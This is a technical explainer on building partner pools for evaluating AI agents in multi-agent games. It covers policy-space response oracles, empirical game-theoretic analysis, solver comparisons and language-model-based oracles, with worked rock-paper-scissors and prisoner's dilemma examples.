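# Building partner pools for agent evaluation with policy-space response oracles and empirical games

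## Why an evaluation needs a pool of partners, and what covering a game means

When an AI agent negotiates, trades or drives among other agents, its conduct depends partly on theirs, so anyone measuring that conduct has to choose the other agents. A partner pool is a set of fixed policies, cooperative or hostile, for the agent to interact with. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a method for growing such a pool automatically. It repeatedly trains a new policy to do as well as possible against the policies already in the pool, and records how they all perform against one another in a table called the empirical game. Researchers developed PSRO to find strong play in very large games, which is a somewhat different use from building tests for an agent.

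A small experiment illustrates why the choice of partner matters. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small open-weight language models play a thirty-round prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose each round to cooperate or defect. The partners were scripts, two of them "generous" and two "extortionate". One model, Qwen3-8B, cooperated 53 percentage points more often with the generous scripts than with the extortionate ones, so an evaluator who used only generous partners would have judged it much more cooperative than one who used only extortionate partners. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model of about the same size, changed its cooperation rate by 2 points. A test with only one kind of partner could not have shown that the two models differ in how much they adjust to their partners.

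Larger models show the same dependence. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 language models through 38 games and found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after its partner had defected. Its overall cooperation rate of 71.5 per cent depends on both the model and the line-up of opponents. The two conditional rates pool many games and opponents, and the frontier models met each opponent only once per game, so the rates don't measure how the model plays against any particular partner. Still, the gap between them is too wide to be explained by small samples.

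Adding more copies of one partner does little more than narrow the error bar around the same answer. Copies of the tested agent can be worse. A model that reciprocates will open by cooperating, receive cooperation in return, and may finish the match without anyone defecting, so the evaluation never tests how it responds to defection. Policies that trained together can also come to rely on each other's habits, which the PSRO literature calls joint-policy correlation. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, include a mode in which every player is a copy of one policy, and they find it useful for diagnosing failures. But they point out that a developer could train on this mode, in which case the results would not show how the agent behaves with unfamiliar partners.

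Their main protocol uses "background populations", policies trained only for testing, which the tested agents never meet beforehand. The successor suite, *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), keeps that rule. Across more than 80 scenarios, Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the group's reward often did worse with unfamiliar partners than agents trained to maximise their own, a difference that training scores would not have revealed. However, Melting Pot's designers chose the situations themselves, and a hand-picked list provides no test for which partners are missing. Such a test requires some account of what the game contains.

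### The terms, with one small matrix

Here is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs Jung and colleagues used. Each cell lists the row player's points first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A policy is a complete rule for acting in a game. In a one-round game, "cooperate" is a complete policy. Over ten rounds, a policy must specify a move for every possible history of the partner's moves. There are 1,023 such histories and therefore 2^1023 deterministic policies, a number with 308 digits. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over policies, such as choosing "cooperate" or "defect" by a coin toss.

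A best response is a policy that earns the most against a given policy or mixture. Here defecting earns 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector, so it is the best response to every policy and mixture. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this matrix.

Regret measures how far a combination is from equilibrium. A player's regret is the gain from switching to a best response while everyone else stays put. If both players cooperate, each has a regret of 2, and the sum is 4. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the method, calls this sum exploitability when the game has two players with opposed interests. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) instead uses the largest single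 regret, which here is 2. Both conventions are sensible, but readers comparing figures across papers need to know which one each paper uses.

The value of low exploitability depends on the kind of game. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and with two players an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a fixed payoff whatever the opponent does. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward, and the difficulty is agreeing on the same plan. The prisoner's dilemma is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly overlap and partly conflict. Mutual defection has zero exploitability in this game, but it gives each player 1 point when mutual cooperation would give each 3.

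### Why a single ranking may not exist

An evaluator can't always avoid the choice of partners by ranking all policies from best to worst and testing against a few strong ones, because some games have no such ranking. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
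| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, no set of ratings can make the higher-rated policy always win. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock, so rock would need a higher rating than itself. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) call a game transitive if the payoff between two agents is the difference between their ratings, and cyclic if every agent's wins and losses cancel out over the whole set of agents. They prove that any symmetric zero-sum game in their class is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic.

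In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, each beating the one before it and the first beating the last. The strategies in that cycle are weak, odd ones that a person would hardly ever play. The researchers hypothesize that cycles are common at middling skill and become rarer towards the top, and they checked this on nine games. A ranking may therefore work well enough among experts, but it works much less well for an evaluation whose tested agent will also meet mediocre partners.

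Cycles also make it risky to remove partners from a pool. In a pool of rock and paper, rock looks useless because it loses to paper and beats nothing. If scissors is added, rock becomes essential because only rock beats scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues observe that an agent that appears dominated may always belong to a cycle the observer has only partly seen.

### Turning a complex game into a meta-game

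A table with 2^1023 rows is too large to write out, but we can pick a manageable number of whole policies and treat each as one move in a smaller game, the meta-game. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) gives poker as an example, where the moves become styles of play such as "aggressive", "tight" and "passive" instead of every bet in every situation. Each cell of the meta-game's table holds the average result of many simulated matches between those styles. If the players are interchangeable, only the number using each style matters, so six players with three styles need 28 entries rather than 729.

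The idea grew out of research on trading and auctions, where writing a simulator was easier than working out an exact game table. Wellman and colleagues trace the earliest explicit case to William Walsh's 2001 doctoral thesis, which studied agents bidding in an auction that decided whether a supply chain would form and who would join it. Walsh simulated combinations of bidding strategies, estimated their payoffs, and looked for approximate equilibria among the strategies he had tried. He then joined a group at IBM that was modelling automated pricing, and their joint 2002 paper argued for this kind of analysis in general. A long research programme at the University of Michigan followed and named the approach empirical game-theoretic analysis. Much of its material came from the Trading Agent Competition, a series of market games in which research groups entered their own trading programs.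 For example, analysing the entries as an empirical game helped to explain why the 2003 supply-chain tournament had bouts of ruinous price cutting.

People wrote the strategies in that competition. In PSRO, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, a learning algorithm produces them, and each new strategy adds a row or a column to the table. An evaluator can add the agent being tested to the same table as another row.

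Wellman and colleagues caution that an empirical game is still a model. The simulator may itself be an approximation, the payoffs are averages of noisy runs, and the table contains only the strategies added to it. Running more simulations reduces the noise but doesn't supply missing strategies. A set of policies can be in equilibrium with one another even when a policy outside the set beats them all.

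### Three things that "coverage" can mean

A pool has *equilibrium coverage* if some mixture of its policies is hard to exploit in the full game, even by policies outside the pool. Population exploitability measures this as the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the pool's policies achieves. This sense of coverage is the closest to what PSRO was built for, and a surprisingly small pool can provide it. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, defecting in every round is a best response to a partner who does the same. A pool that holds only "always defect" therefore has complete equilibrium coverage, but it is close to useless for testing whether an agent can cooperate.

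*Response coverage* means that for each different best response the game can require, the pool includes a partner that requires it. Take tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. Against it, cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32 points, while defecting throughout earns 14. Without tit-for-tat or a similar partner in the pool, the tested agent never faces a situation where holding back earns more. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) gives the nearest formal treatment, grouping possible teammates by the best response they require. Its minimum coverage set contains a best response to every possible teammate, and removing any member would leave some teammate without one. One teammate from each group is then enough for coverage. The paper defines these groups for common-payoff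 games, and partners in a game with conflicting interests may not divide so neatly.

Response coverage does not imply equilibrium coverage. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, defection is the only best response, so a pool with a single partner that always cooperates has full response coverage, but it is also as exploitable as a pool can be.

*Behaviour coverage* is about the range of ways partners could behave, whether or not the differences change what the tested agent should do. Consider a pool for a ten-round game with one partner that always cooperates, one that tosses a coin and one that always defects. The pool looks varied, with cooperation rates from 0 to 100 per cent, but its response coverage is poor because none of the partners reacts to anything, so the best response to each is to defect in every round.

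A pool can also lack weak players, which matters because real partners do not always play well. Affonso found that LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22.2 per cent) than after cooperation (14.3 per cent), a pattern that matches no equilibrium strategy he knew of. A search for strong opponents is unlikely to produce such a partner, but a deployed agent could meet one. Balduzzi and colleagues say they have no interest in "agents that lose in new and surprising ways". That is surely right for training a champion, but whether an evaluation should include such agents depends on which partners the agent will meet once deployed.

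The vocabulary in this literature is not settled. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) separates diversity in what policies do from "response diversity", which it uses to mean that policies get different payoffs against the same opponents. Two partners can differ in this way and still have the same best response.

### One mixture for training, another for scoring

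The policies in a pool are weighted for two purposes that are easy to confuse. While the pool is growing, a mixture σ over its policies π₁, π₂, … sets the training objective for the next partner, which is a policy π that maximizes Σⱼ σⱼ u(π, πⱼ), where u is the payoff to the policy named first. Bighashdel and colleagues call the rule that produces σ the meta-strategy solver. When the pool is finished, a tested agent a receives the final score Σⱼ wⱼ u(a, πⱼ), where the weights w need not equal σ. Rahman and colleagues make a similar distinction between an average over the teammates an agent trains with and an average over the unseen teammates used to evaluate it.

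Rock-paper-scissors shows how the weights on a pool's policies affect which partner the search adds next. Suppose the pool contains only rock and paper. The equilibrium of that two-policy meta-game puts all its weight on paper. This is a good training target because the best response to paper is scissors, the partner the pool lacks. With equal weights on rock and paper, the search would stall, because the best response is paper, which is already in the pool.

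For scoring, though, equal weights work better than putting all the weight on paper. With all the weight on paper, an agent that plays only scissors gets the maximum score of 1, even though rock beats it every time. Equal weights give it 0, which is fairer. But under equal weights, adding a duplicate partner can change an agent's score. An agent that always plays rock scores 0 against the full pool of three, but 0.25 if a second copy of scissors is added.

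## How PSRO builds a pool one best response at a time

PSRO extends an algorithm called double oracle. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) used double oracle to plan a route for a robot that has to cross a building while an opponent tries to spot it with hidden sensors.

The planner picks a route and the opponent picks where to put the sensors, each without knowing the other's choice. A route costs the robot something for distance and more for every stretch in view of a sensor. The opponent wants that cost to be high, so the game is zero-sum. Its full table would need a row for every possible route, which is far too many to write out. Finding one good route is easy, though. Once the planner assumes fixed probabilities for the sensor positions, an ordinary shortest-path search returns the cheapest route. An oracle is a procedure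 of this kind, which takes the other side's mixture and returns a best response to it. Double oracle uses one for each player:

1. Start with a small table that holds one arbitrary route and one arbitrary sensor placement.
2. Solve the small table for an equilibrium, which gives a mixture p over its routes and a mixture q over its placements.
3. Search all routes for the cheapest one against q, and all placements for the most costly one against p.
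4. Add both to the table and go back to step 2.

Let V(p, q) be the robot's expected cost, and let v be the value of the full game, meaning the cost when both sides play an equilibrium. The two searches in step 3 give a lower and an upper bound on v:

min_r V(r, q) ≤ v ≤ max_c V(p, c)

By playing q, the opponent guarantees a cost of at least the number on the left, because no route does better against q. By playing p, the planner guarantees a cost no higher than the number on the right. The gap between the two bounds is the exploitability of the pair (p, q). The algorithm can therefore stop once the gap falls below a chosen tolerance, which limits how far the answer can be from the value of the game.

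McMahan and colleagues prove that double oracle reaches an equilibrium of any finite two-player zero-sum matrix game. Because the game has finitely many routes and placements, the searches must eventually return two best responses that are already in the small table. Since p and q are in equilibrium in that table, neither response can improve on them. The two bounds are therefore equal, and p and q are also an equilibrium of the full game.

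On a map of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, double oracle finished in 18.3 seconds after 30 rounds, while a standard linear-programming solver took 8,713 seconds to solve the whole game, partly because it ran short of memory. On a smaller map with 328 placements, double oracle took 47 rounds. It adds at most one placement per round, so at least 280 of the 328 never entered the table. McMahan and colleagues expected some strategies to be left out, such as routes that take the robot far out of its way. Leaving them out has no downside when planning a route, but it is less obviously good when building a partner pool, because each strategy left out is a partner that the tested agent will never meet.

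### From double oracle to PSRO

Fourteen years later, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, carried the idea over to policies that a neural network learns. Bighashdel and colleagues list three ways in which the result is more general than double oracle. The mixture to train against can come from any rule, the best responses can be approximate (the next section takes up what that costs), and simulated matches supply the payoffs. One pass through the loop goes like this:

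1. Each player starts with a seed policy. Lanctot and colleagues used one that chooses every action at random with equal probability.
2. Simulated matches between all combinations of policies fill in the payoff table.
3. The meta-strategy solver turns the table into a mixture σᵢ for each player i.
4. For each player, the oracle trains a new policy π′ to maximise its expected payoff uᵢ(π′, π₋ᵢ), where π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies, drawn from their mixtures σ₋ᵢ.
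5. The new policies join the pool, and further matches fill in the missing cells. With two players and K policies each, one new policy per player means 2K + 1 new cells.
6. The loop stops after a set number of rounds, or once the estimated regret of the current mixture is small enough.

In step 4, each training episode draws one opponent from the mixture and keeps it fixed. The learner isn't told which opponent it faces, so it has to do well on average or identify the opponent from its first moves. Because the opponents don't learn, the learner can treat them as part of an unchanging environment, and any single-agent reinforcement-learning method can serve as the oracle. When several agents learn at once, each faces opponents that change as it trains, and many learning algorithms lose their guarantees.

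PSRO inherits the convergence guarantee of double oracle when the solver computes a Nash equilibrium. According to Bighashdel and colleagues, the loop eventually reaches an equilibrium in finite games as long as the oracle has a non-zero chance of finding a policy that improves on the current mixture whenever one exists. In the worst case, this can take a very large number of rounds. The guarantee covers only the end of the run, and before then the exploitability of the equilibrium mixture can rise from one round to the next, in the worst case until the last round. So an evaluator who stops at round 20 can't assume that round's equilibrium is harder to exploit than the one from round 10.

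### What the solver changes

Several older algorithms are PSRO with a particular solver. In the table below, each list of weights runs from a player's oldest policy to its newest, and the last entry is the weight of the policy still in training. K is the number of finished policies.

| Weights on the other player's policies | Algorithm |
|---|---|
| (0, …, 0, 1, 0) | Iterated best response: train against the latest finished policy |
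| (1/K, …, 1/K, 0) | Fictitious play: train against the average of all finished policies |
| Nash equilibrium of the payoff table, two players | Double oracle |
| (0, …, 0, 0, 1) | Independent reinforcement learning: train against a partner who is still learning |

The methods behave differently in rock-paper-scissors. Starting from Rock, iterated best response trains Paper, then Scissors, then Rock again, and repeats this cycle forever. Fictitious play adds Paper, averages over Rock and Paper, and gets Paper a second time. It keeps the duplicate because it would stall if it weighted each distinct policy equally. With two copies of Paper in the average, Scissors is as good a reply as Paper, and with three copies it is better, earning 0.5 against 0.25. Double oracle puts all its weight on Paper as soon as Paper joins the pool, so it gets Scissors in the next round. When each best response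 takes days to train, each extra copy of Paper in fictitious play adds days to the run.

Double oracle has a weakness of its own, because an equilibrium may put no weight at all on most of the pool. Lanctot and colleagues therefore proposed a compromise that they call projected replicator dynamics. Replicator dynamics come from evolutionary theory, where a type spreads if it does better than the population's average. Write x for the first player's weights, y for the second player's and A for the first player's payoffs. The weight on policy k then changes at the rate

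dxₖ/dt = xₖ[(Ay)ₖ − xᵀAy]

The first term in the brackets is what policy k earns against y, and the second is what the whole mixture earns. A policy gains weight if it earns more than the mixture, and its weight shrinks towards zero if it earns less. To keep every policy in the mixture, the solver checks the weights after each small step. If any weight is below γ/(K + 1), where K + 1 is now the number of policies in the table and γ is a number between 0 and 1, the solver moves to the nearest mixture in which every policy has at least that much. With γ = 0.4 and ten policies, each policy keeps at least 4 per cent, and the dynamics determine how the remaining 60 per cent is divided.

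With only Rock and Paper in the pool, γ = 0.4 gives a target of 20 per cent Rock and 80 per cent Paper. Scissors earns 0.6 against it and Paper earns 0.2, so the search still finds Scissors. If γ is above two thirds, Paper becomes the better reply and the search stalls, just as it does under equal weights. The floor gives the new policy practice against more of the pool, but it may make the search less likely to find what the pool lacks. The best value depends on the aim. Lanctot and colleagues tried several in Leduc poker, a two-round game with six cards, using a parallel version of PSRO, and found that γ = 0.4 gave the lowest exploitability while γ = 0.1 was best for winning chips from fixed opponents.

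### A five-strategy game that leaves out a partner

A small zero-sum game shows what the convergence guarantee covers. It has Rock, Paper and Scissors with their usual payoffs, and two more strategies, D and T. D loses 0.5 to each of the first three. T draws with each of them but loses 1 to D. The table gives the row player's payoff.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | D | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
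| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **D** | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| **T** | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

This example starts PSRO from Rock, with exact payoffs, an exact oracle and a Nash solver. Both players have the same options, so they share one pool.

| Pool | Equilibrium of the pool | Best response in the full game | Exploitability of that equilibrium | Population exploitability |
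|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | Paper, earning 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Rock, Paper | Paper | Scissors, earning 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Rock, Paper, Scissors | One third each | Nothing earns more than 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loop stops once the pool contains Rock, Paper and Scissors. This pool is perfect by the measure PSRO is designed to optimize, because playing each policy with probability one third is an equilibrium of the full game that no strategy can exploit.

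An agent that always plays T draws every match against this pool, so it scores 0 however the evaluator weights the partners. The unexploitable mixture also scores 0, and nothing in the results distinguishes the two agents. But D, which isn't in the pool, wins 1 point against T every time. The pool also lacks response coverage, because T is the only single strategy to which D is the best reply, and T isn't in the pool either.

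The gap comes from the objective, which selects each new policy for its payoff against the current pool. D does badly against that pool and is valuable only for exposing T. Better training or a longer run would not have helped, since the oracle was exact and the loop ran to its natural end. A different solver would not have helped either, because D loses 0.5 to every mixture of Rock, Paper and Scissors, while at least one of those three always earns 0 or more. The floor in projected replicator dynamics only spreads weight over policies already in the pool, so it cannot make D a best response.

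When they introduced PSRO, Lanctot and colleagues similarly warned that responses to an equilibrium will fail to generalise to parts of a zero-sum game that no equilibrium strategy reaches. In games with more than two players or partly shared interests, they added, these responses will also overfit to one equilibrium among several. D is in the part of our game that no equilibrium strategy reaches. An equal mix of Rock, Paper and Scissors gains 0.5 on average against D and at least breaks even on average against everything else, so no equilibrium strategy can include D.

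The seed is one of two details of the set-up that affect whether D turns up. Starting from T, the loop adds D, then one of Rock, Paper and Scissors, and then the other two, and ends with all five strategies. That pool and the pool of three both have a population exploitability of zero, so the measure doesn't distinguish them. Starting from the uniformly random policy that Lanctot and colleagues used, the loop again ends without D as a separate policy. The random policy plays D a fifth of the time and beats T by 0.2 on average, but the final equilibrium gives it no weight. An evaluator who kept the random policy in the test and looked at its matches separately would see a hint of the problem.

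The other detail is how the program breaks ties, which can determine whether the evaluator finds the weakness. Against the final mixture, T earns 0, as do Rock, Paper and Scissors. A program that stops when no policy earns more than the current mixture will halt here, but one that stops only when the oracle returns a policy already in the pool might add T. The enlarged pool has many equilibria, and if the solver picks one with more than a third of its weight on T, D becomes the best response and enters the pool.

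The example is artificial, and we can't infer from it how often real games contain something like D. But an agent could plausibly do well against strong opponents and badly against a clumsy one, and convergence is no evidence that the pool would expose that weakness.

### Partners that depend on each other's habits

A pool can also go wrong because of how its members learned to play. Lanctot and colleagues devised a way to measure joint-policy correlation, the reliance on a training partner's habits, and applied it to independent reinforcement learning, the last row in the table of solvers. They ran the same training several times, changing only the random seed, and then paired the first player from each run with the second player from every run. Each pairing played 100 episodes, and they recorded the average of the two players' rewards added together. If D̄ is the mean for pairs that trained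 together and Ō the mean for pairs that didn't, the proportional loss is

R₋ = (D̄ − Ō) / D̄

Their main test was a game of laser tag on a grid. Each agent sees only the area around it, mostly ahead, and earns a point when it hits the other twice with a light beam. An agent loses no points when hit, so the two rewards can rise or fall together. They compared independent learners with deep cognitive hierarchies, the parallel version of PSRO mentioned above. That version trains a preset number of levels at once, ten in this test, each against a mixture of policies from its own and lower levels.

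| Laser-tag map | Loss, independent learners | Loss, PSRO variant |
|---|---|---|
| small2 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| small3 | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| small4 | 71.7% | 15.0% |

On the first map, independent learners earned 30.44 points with the partner they had trained with and 20.03 with a stranger from an identical training run. The loss grew as the maps got larger and the agents could see less of them. The averages for small3 imply losses of 60.7 and 13.1 per cent, so that row is less certain, but the methods clearly differ either way. In two similar grid games, one about collecting apples and one in which both agents have to reach a destination, independent learners lost almost nothing with strangers. Lanctot and colleagues presume that those games need no coordination.

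Most of the benefit came from the first few levels. On small4, the loss was 24.6 per cent with three levels and 15.6 per cent with five, and going on to ten hardly changed it. Using only the top-level policy instead of the whole mixture gave losses of 14.7, 27.0 and 11.8 per cent on the three maps. The mixture was clearly better on two maps and slightly worse on the third.

These results give evaluators a reason to be wary of partners taken from a single joint training run. Such a partner may play badly with the tested agent because it relies on the habits of the partner it trained with, and the evaluator may then wrongly blame the tested agent. Training against a mixture reduces that risk. However, the "strangers" in this experiment shared the same algorithm, network and training settings, so a loss of 5.5 per cent between them doesn't mean that the policies would cope as well with a person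 or with an agent built in some other way.

In the same paper's poker experiments, Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO and its parallel version with neural fictitious self-play, a way of doing fictitious play with reinforcement learning. PSRO reduced exploitability faster at first but then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play ended with lower exploitability. But PSRO won more from fixed opponents. The researchers think this is probably because its policies train against a range of opponents and learn to adapt to a weak one during play. An evaluator will learn more about the tested agent from a partner that punishes mistakes than from one that merely plays safe, even if the second is closer to equilibrium.

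### Comparing solvers as training targets

Many researchers have since proposed other solvers, and *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve to design a new solver. AlphaEvolve uses a language model, in this case Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rewrite a program repeatedly, and keeps the versions that score well. A program scored well if PSRO ended with low exploitability on four training games. The researchers then tested the best-scoring program on those four games and fourteen others, which included small versions of poker, the bidding game Goofspiel, Liar's Dice, Colonel Blotto and Battleship. They computed every best response and payoff exactly, so neither training failures nor noisy estimates could favour one solver over another.

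The search produced a program called SHOR-PSRO, short for Smoothed Hybrid Optimistic Regret. Its core is a form of regret matching, a method that steps through the payoff table many times and weights each policy in proportion to how much better the player would have done so far by always using it. The language model added other features, including extra weight on whichever policy currently earns most, a bonus for rarely used policies, and schedules that fade both out as the pool grows. It also wrote separate solvers for choosing training targets and computing the final mixture.

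Li and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. Without the regret-matching core, exploitability on a typical test game rose about eighteenfold. Removing either the pull towards the best single policy or the schedules improved results on the test games very slightly. They then wrote a much shorter solver by hand, called Projection Matching or PM-PSRO. At each step, it takes what every policy in the pool earns against the opponent's current mixture, subtracts the unweighted average of those payoffs, and adds the result to a running total for that policy. Policies with positive totals share the weight in proportion to those totals, and the solver returns the average of its mixtures over all steps. On a typical test game, PM-PSRO's exploitability was about 13 per cent lower than SHOR-PSRO's.

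After 100 rounds, both new solvers ranked in the top three on all 18 games in a comparison with five established ones: uniform weights, Nash equilibrium, α-Rank, projected replicator dynamics and ordinary regret matching. Li and colleagues report that the new solvers had the lowest exploitability on 12 games. The Nash solver was included in the 15 two-player games, so the new solvers beat it in at least nine of those 12. Li and colleagues also generated random constant-sum games with three to five players and 20 to 100 actions each, a thousand for every combination they tried. The new solvers beat all the established ones tested on these games, most of which stopped improving before the halfway point. The Nash solver was not tested there because its linear program works only for two players. Li and colleagues left out random two-player games since, they say, linear programming solves them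 exactly.

These rankings depend on both the quality of the pool and the quality of the mixture that a solver finally draws from it. The earlier pool of Rock and Paper, for example, has an exploitability of 2 when weighted by its equilibrium, 1 with equal weights, and 2/3 with the best available mixture. (Li and colleagues average over the players instead of adding, which would halve all three numbers.) Bighashdel and colleagues report an argument by Wang and Wellman that anyone comparing solvers should score all the resulting pools with one fixed measure, preferably population exploitability. The main comparison by Li and colleagues doesn't do this.

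One of their ablations comes closer to isolating the effect of the training target. They kept SHOR-PSRO's final scoring rule but used the scoring solver for training as well. Exploitability on a typical test game rose about three and a half times. Since the scoring rule hadn't changed, the difference must lie in the pools, so the choice of training target matters. Using the training solver for both jobs did no harm. The scoring solver probably works worse for training because it returns only its last internal step, which may be a lopsided mixture to train against, while the training solver averages over its steps.

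It is unclear how far the ranking carries over to other games. The evidence comes from a single run of AlphaEvolve, and three of the five game families appear in both the training and the test games. The games are all competitive, and exact calculation limited the study to those with fewer than 350,000 distinguishable situations. An evaluator who wants a hard-to-exploit pool from a fixed number of rounds has good reason to try PM-PSRO, which fits in a few dozen lines of code. But the study measured only exploitability, and the pool of Rock, Paper and Scissors would get a perfect score on that measure even though nothing in it can beat T.

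## How each new partner is found, and what an imperfect search misses

As the previous section explained, keeping the opponents fixed lets PSRO use a single-agent learning method as its oracle. To see why, suppose the learner takes action a in state s, and the opponent's policy π picks action b with probability π(b | s). If T stands for the rules of the game, the chance of moving to state s′ is

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b)

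Here s includes everything the opponent's choice depends on. Since π is fixed, P is fixed too, so for the learner the opponent is another source of chance, like dice.

A mixture of opponents makes the problem harder, because the learner isn't told which one it has drawn. For example, the partner in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma might be equally likely to play tit-for-tat or to defect every time. A policy that counts rounds but can't remember the partner's moves averages at most 16.5 points. A better policy cooperates in round one. If the partner also cooperated, the policy keeps cooperating and defects only in round ten. Otherwise it defects from round two onwards. This policy averages 20.5 points, and no policy can do better. An oracle that trains a network without memory can't find it, however long the training lasts.

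### Ways of searching

Most PSRO oracles use reinforcement learning. The learner plays many matches against opponents drawn from the mixture, and the training algorithm adjusts the learner's parameters to make actions that led to higher payoffs more likely. Training can end at a policy that no small change improves, even though a very different policy would get a higher payoff. Training also takes a lot of compute, so some versions of PSRO share one network among many policies.

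Tree search does much of its computation during play. Before each move, Monte Carlo tree search simulates many continuations of the game, drawing the opponents' moves from their fixed policies. It runs more simulations of moves that have gone well so far. Bighashdel and colleagues describe a version that scores continuations by measures such as the players' combined payoff instead of the searcher's own. An evaluator could use this version to find partners that look for joint gains. *Strategist*, from 2025, pairs tree search with a language model that writes high-level strategies in words.

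Evolutionary search makes random changes to a population of candidate policies and keeps the policies that score highest against the mixture. It needs only a score for each candidate, so it also works on programs, which have no parameters to adjust gradually. In a University of Alberta dissertation, Sadmine (2024) points out that the space of programs is very large and discontinuous. Changing one symbol can completely alter how a program plays or stop it from running. Sadmine therefore used a language model to write the programs the search starts from.

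A language model can also act as the whole oracle. Bachrach, Toledo and colleagues (2025) did this for checkers in *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies*. They gave CodeLlama-7b, a small model, the full code of the current equilibrium mixture and asked for a program to beat it. They repeated the request several times, played each candidate against the mixture 1,000 times, and added the one with the highest win rate. After five rounds, the three original programs made up three eighths of the pool but held only about a quarter of the equilibrium weight. The newer programs were therefore better against this pool, but the researchers didn't test them against outside opponents.

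*PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added an entry requirement. A language model writes programs that play games such as robot sumo wrestling, fixes code that crashes, and revises the programs' strategies after analysing records of their matches. A program joins the main pool only if it wins more than 60 per cent of its matches against opponents sampled from that pool. This keeps out weak programs but can also keep out a partner that the pool needs. For example, Scissors would be rejected from a pool of Rock and Paper because it wins only half its matches.

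Other researchers have varied what the model responds to and what it produces. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) has the model write and revise a program in response to its opponents' source code. In *Game of Thoughts* (2025), Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues have the model choose actions directly. They found that its unaided choices can be easy to exploit, and they had the model refine those choices by simulating games against itself.

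### Code-Space Response Oracles

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a language-model oracle with a reinforcement-learning one and tests both on outside opponents. Its method, CSRO, runs PSRO with a Nash solver, and Gemini 2.5 Pro writes each new policy as a Python program. The prompt contains the rules, the required program format, and either the source code or a plain-language summary of the opponents that have weight in the current equilibrium. Another call to a language model can write the summary. To keep the prompt short, the researchers sometimes included only opponents above a minimum weight, or only the five with the most weight.

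Three methods turn the prompt into a policy. ZeroShot takes the model's first program. LinearRefinement plays that program against the mixture and, if it loses on average, gives the model the score and asks for another version. It keeps a revision only if the score improves, and stops when a program no longer loses on average or after ten revisions. The third method uses AlphaEvolve, the program-rewriting system from the previous section, and scores each program by its payoff against the mixture.

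LinearRefinement's test for accepting a new program is easy to pass. In a symmetric zero-sum game, every policy with weight in the equilibrium breaks even against that equilibrium, so a copy of an existing partner would pass. If all ten revisions lose, the loop adds the best losing program anyway.

The first test was rock-paper-scissors over 1,000 throws, which gives a program time to find patterns in its opponent's moves. After 20 rounds of the loop, Hennes and colleagues played each method's final mixture against 43 hand-written competition programs. In the table, the worst loss is a method's average loss to the program that beat it by the most, and the combined score is the method's mean return minus that loss.

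| Method | Mean return | Worst loss | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRO: AlphaEvolve, summaries | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| CSRO: LinearRefinement, code of top five | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| CSRO: LinearRefinement, summaries | 99.3 | 31.6 | 67.7 |
| CSRO: ZeroShot, summaries | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| CSRO: ZeroShot, no opponent information | 135.3 | 614.2 | −478.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B, a language model choosing each throw | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
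| Contextual regret minimization | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
| PSRO with reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |

Random throws would average zero against every program, so PSRO with reinforcement learning did much worse than chance. In an extended abstract of the same work, Hennes and colleagues attribute this to a failure to generalise. They had tuned the oracle's settings and given its network a memory, but they tried only one learning algorithm, and another might have done better. Contextual regret minimization learns by playing against itself and uses no language model. Its combined score, from an earlier study, is higher than the average for any version of CSRO.

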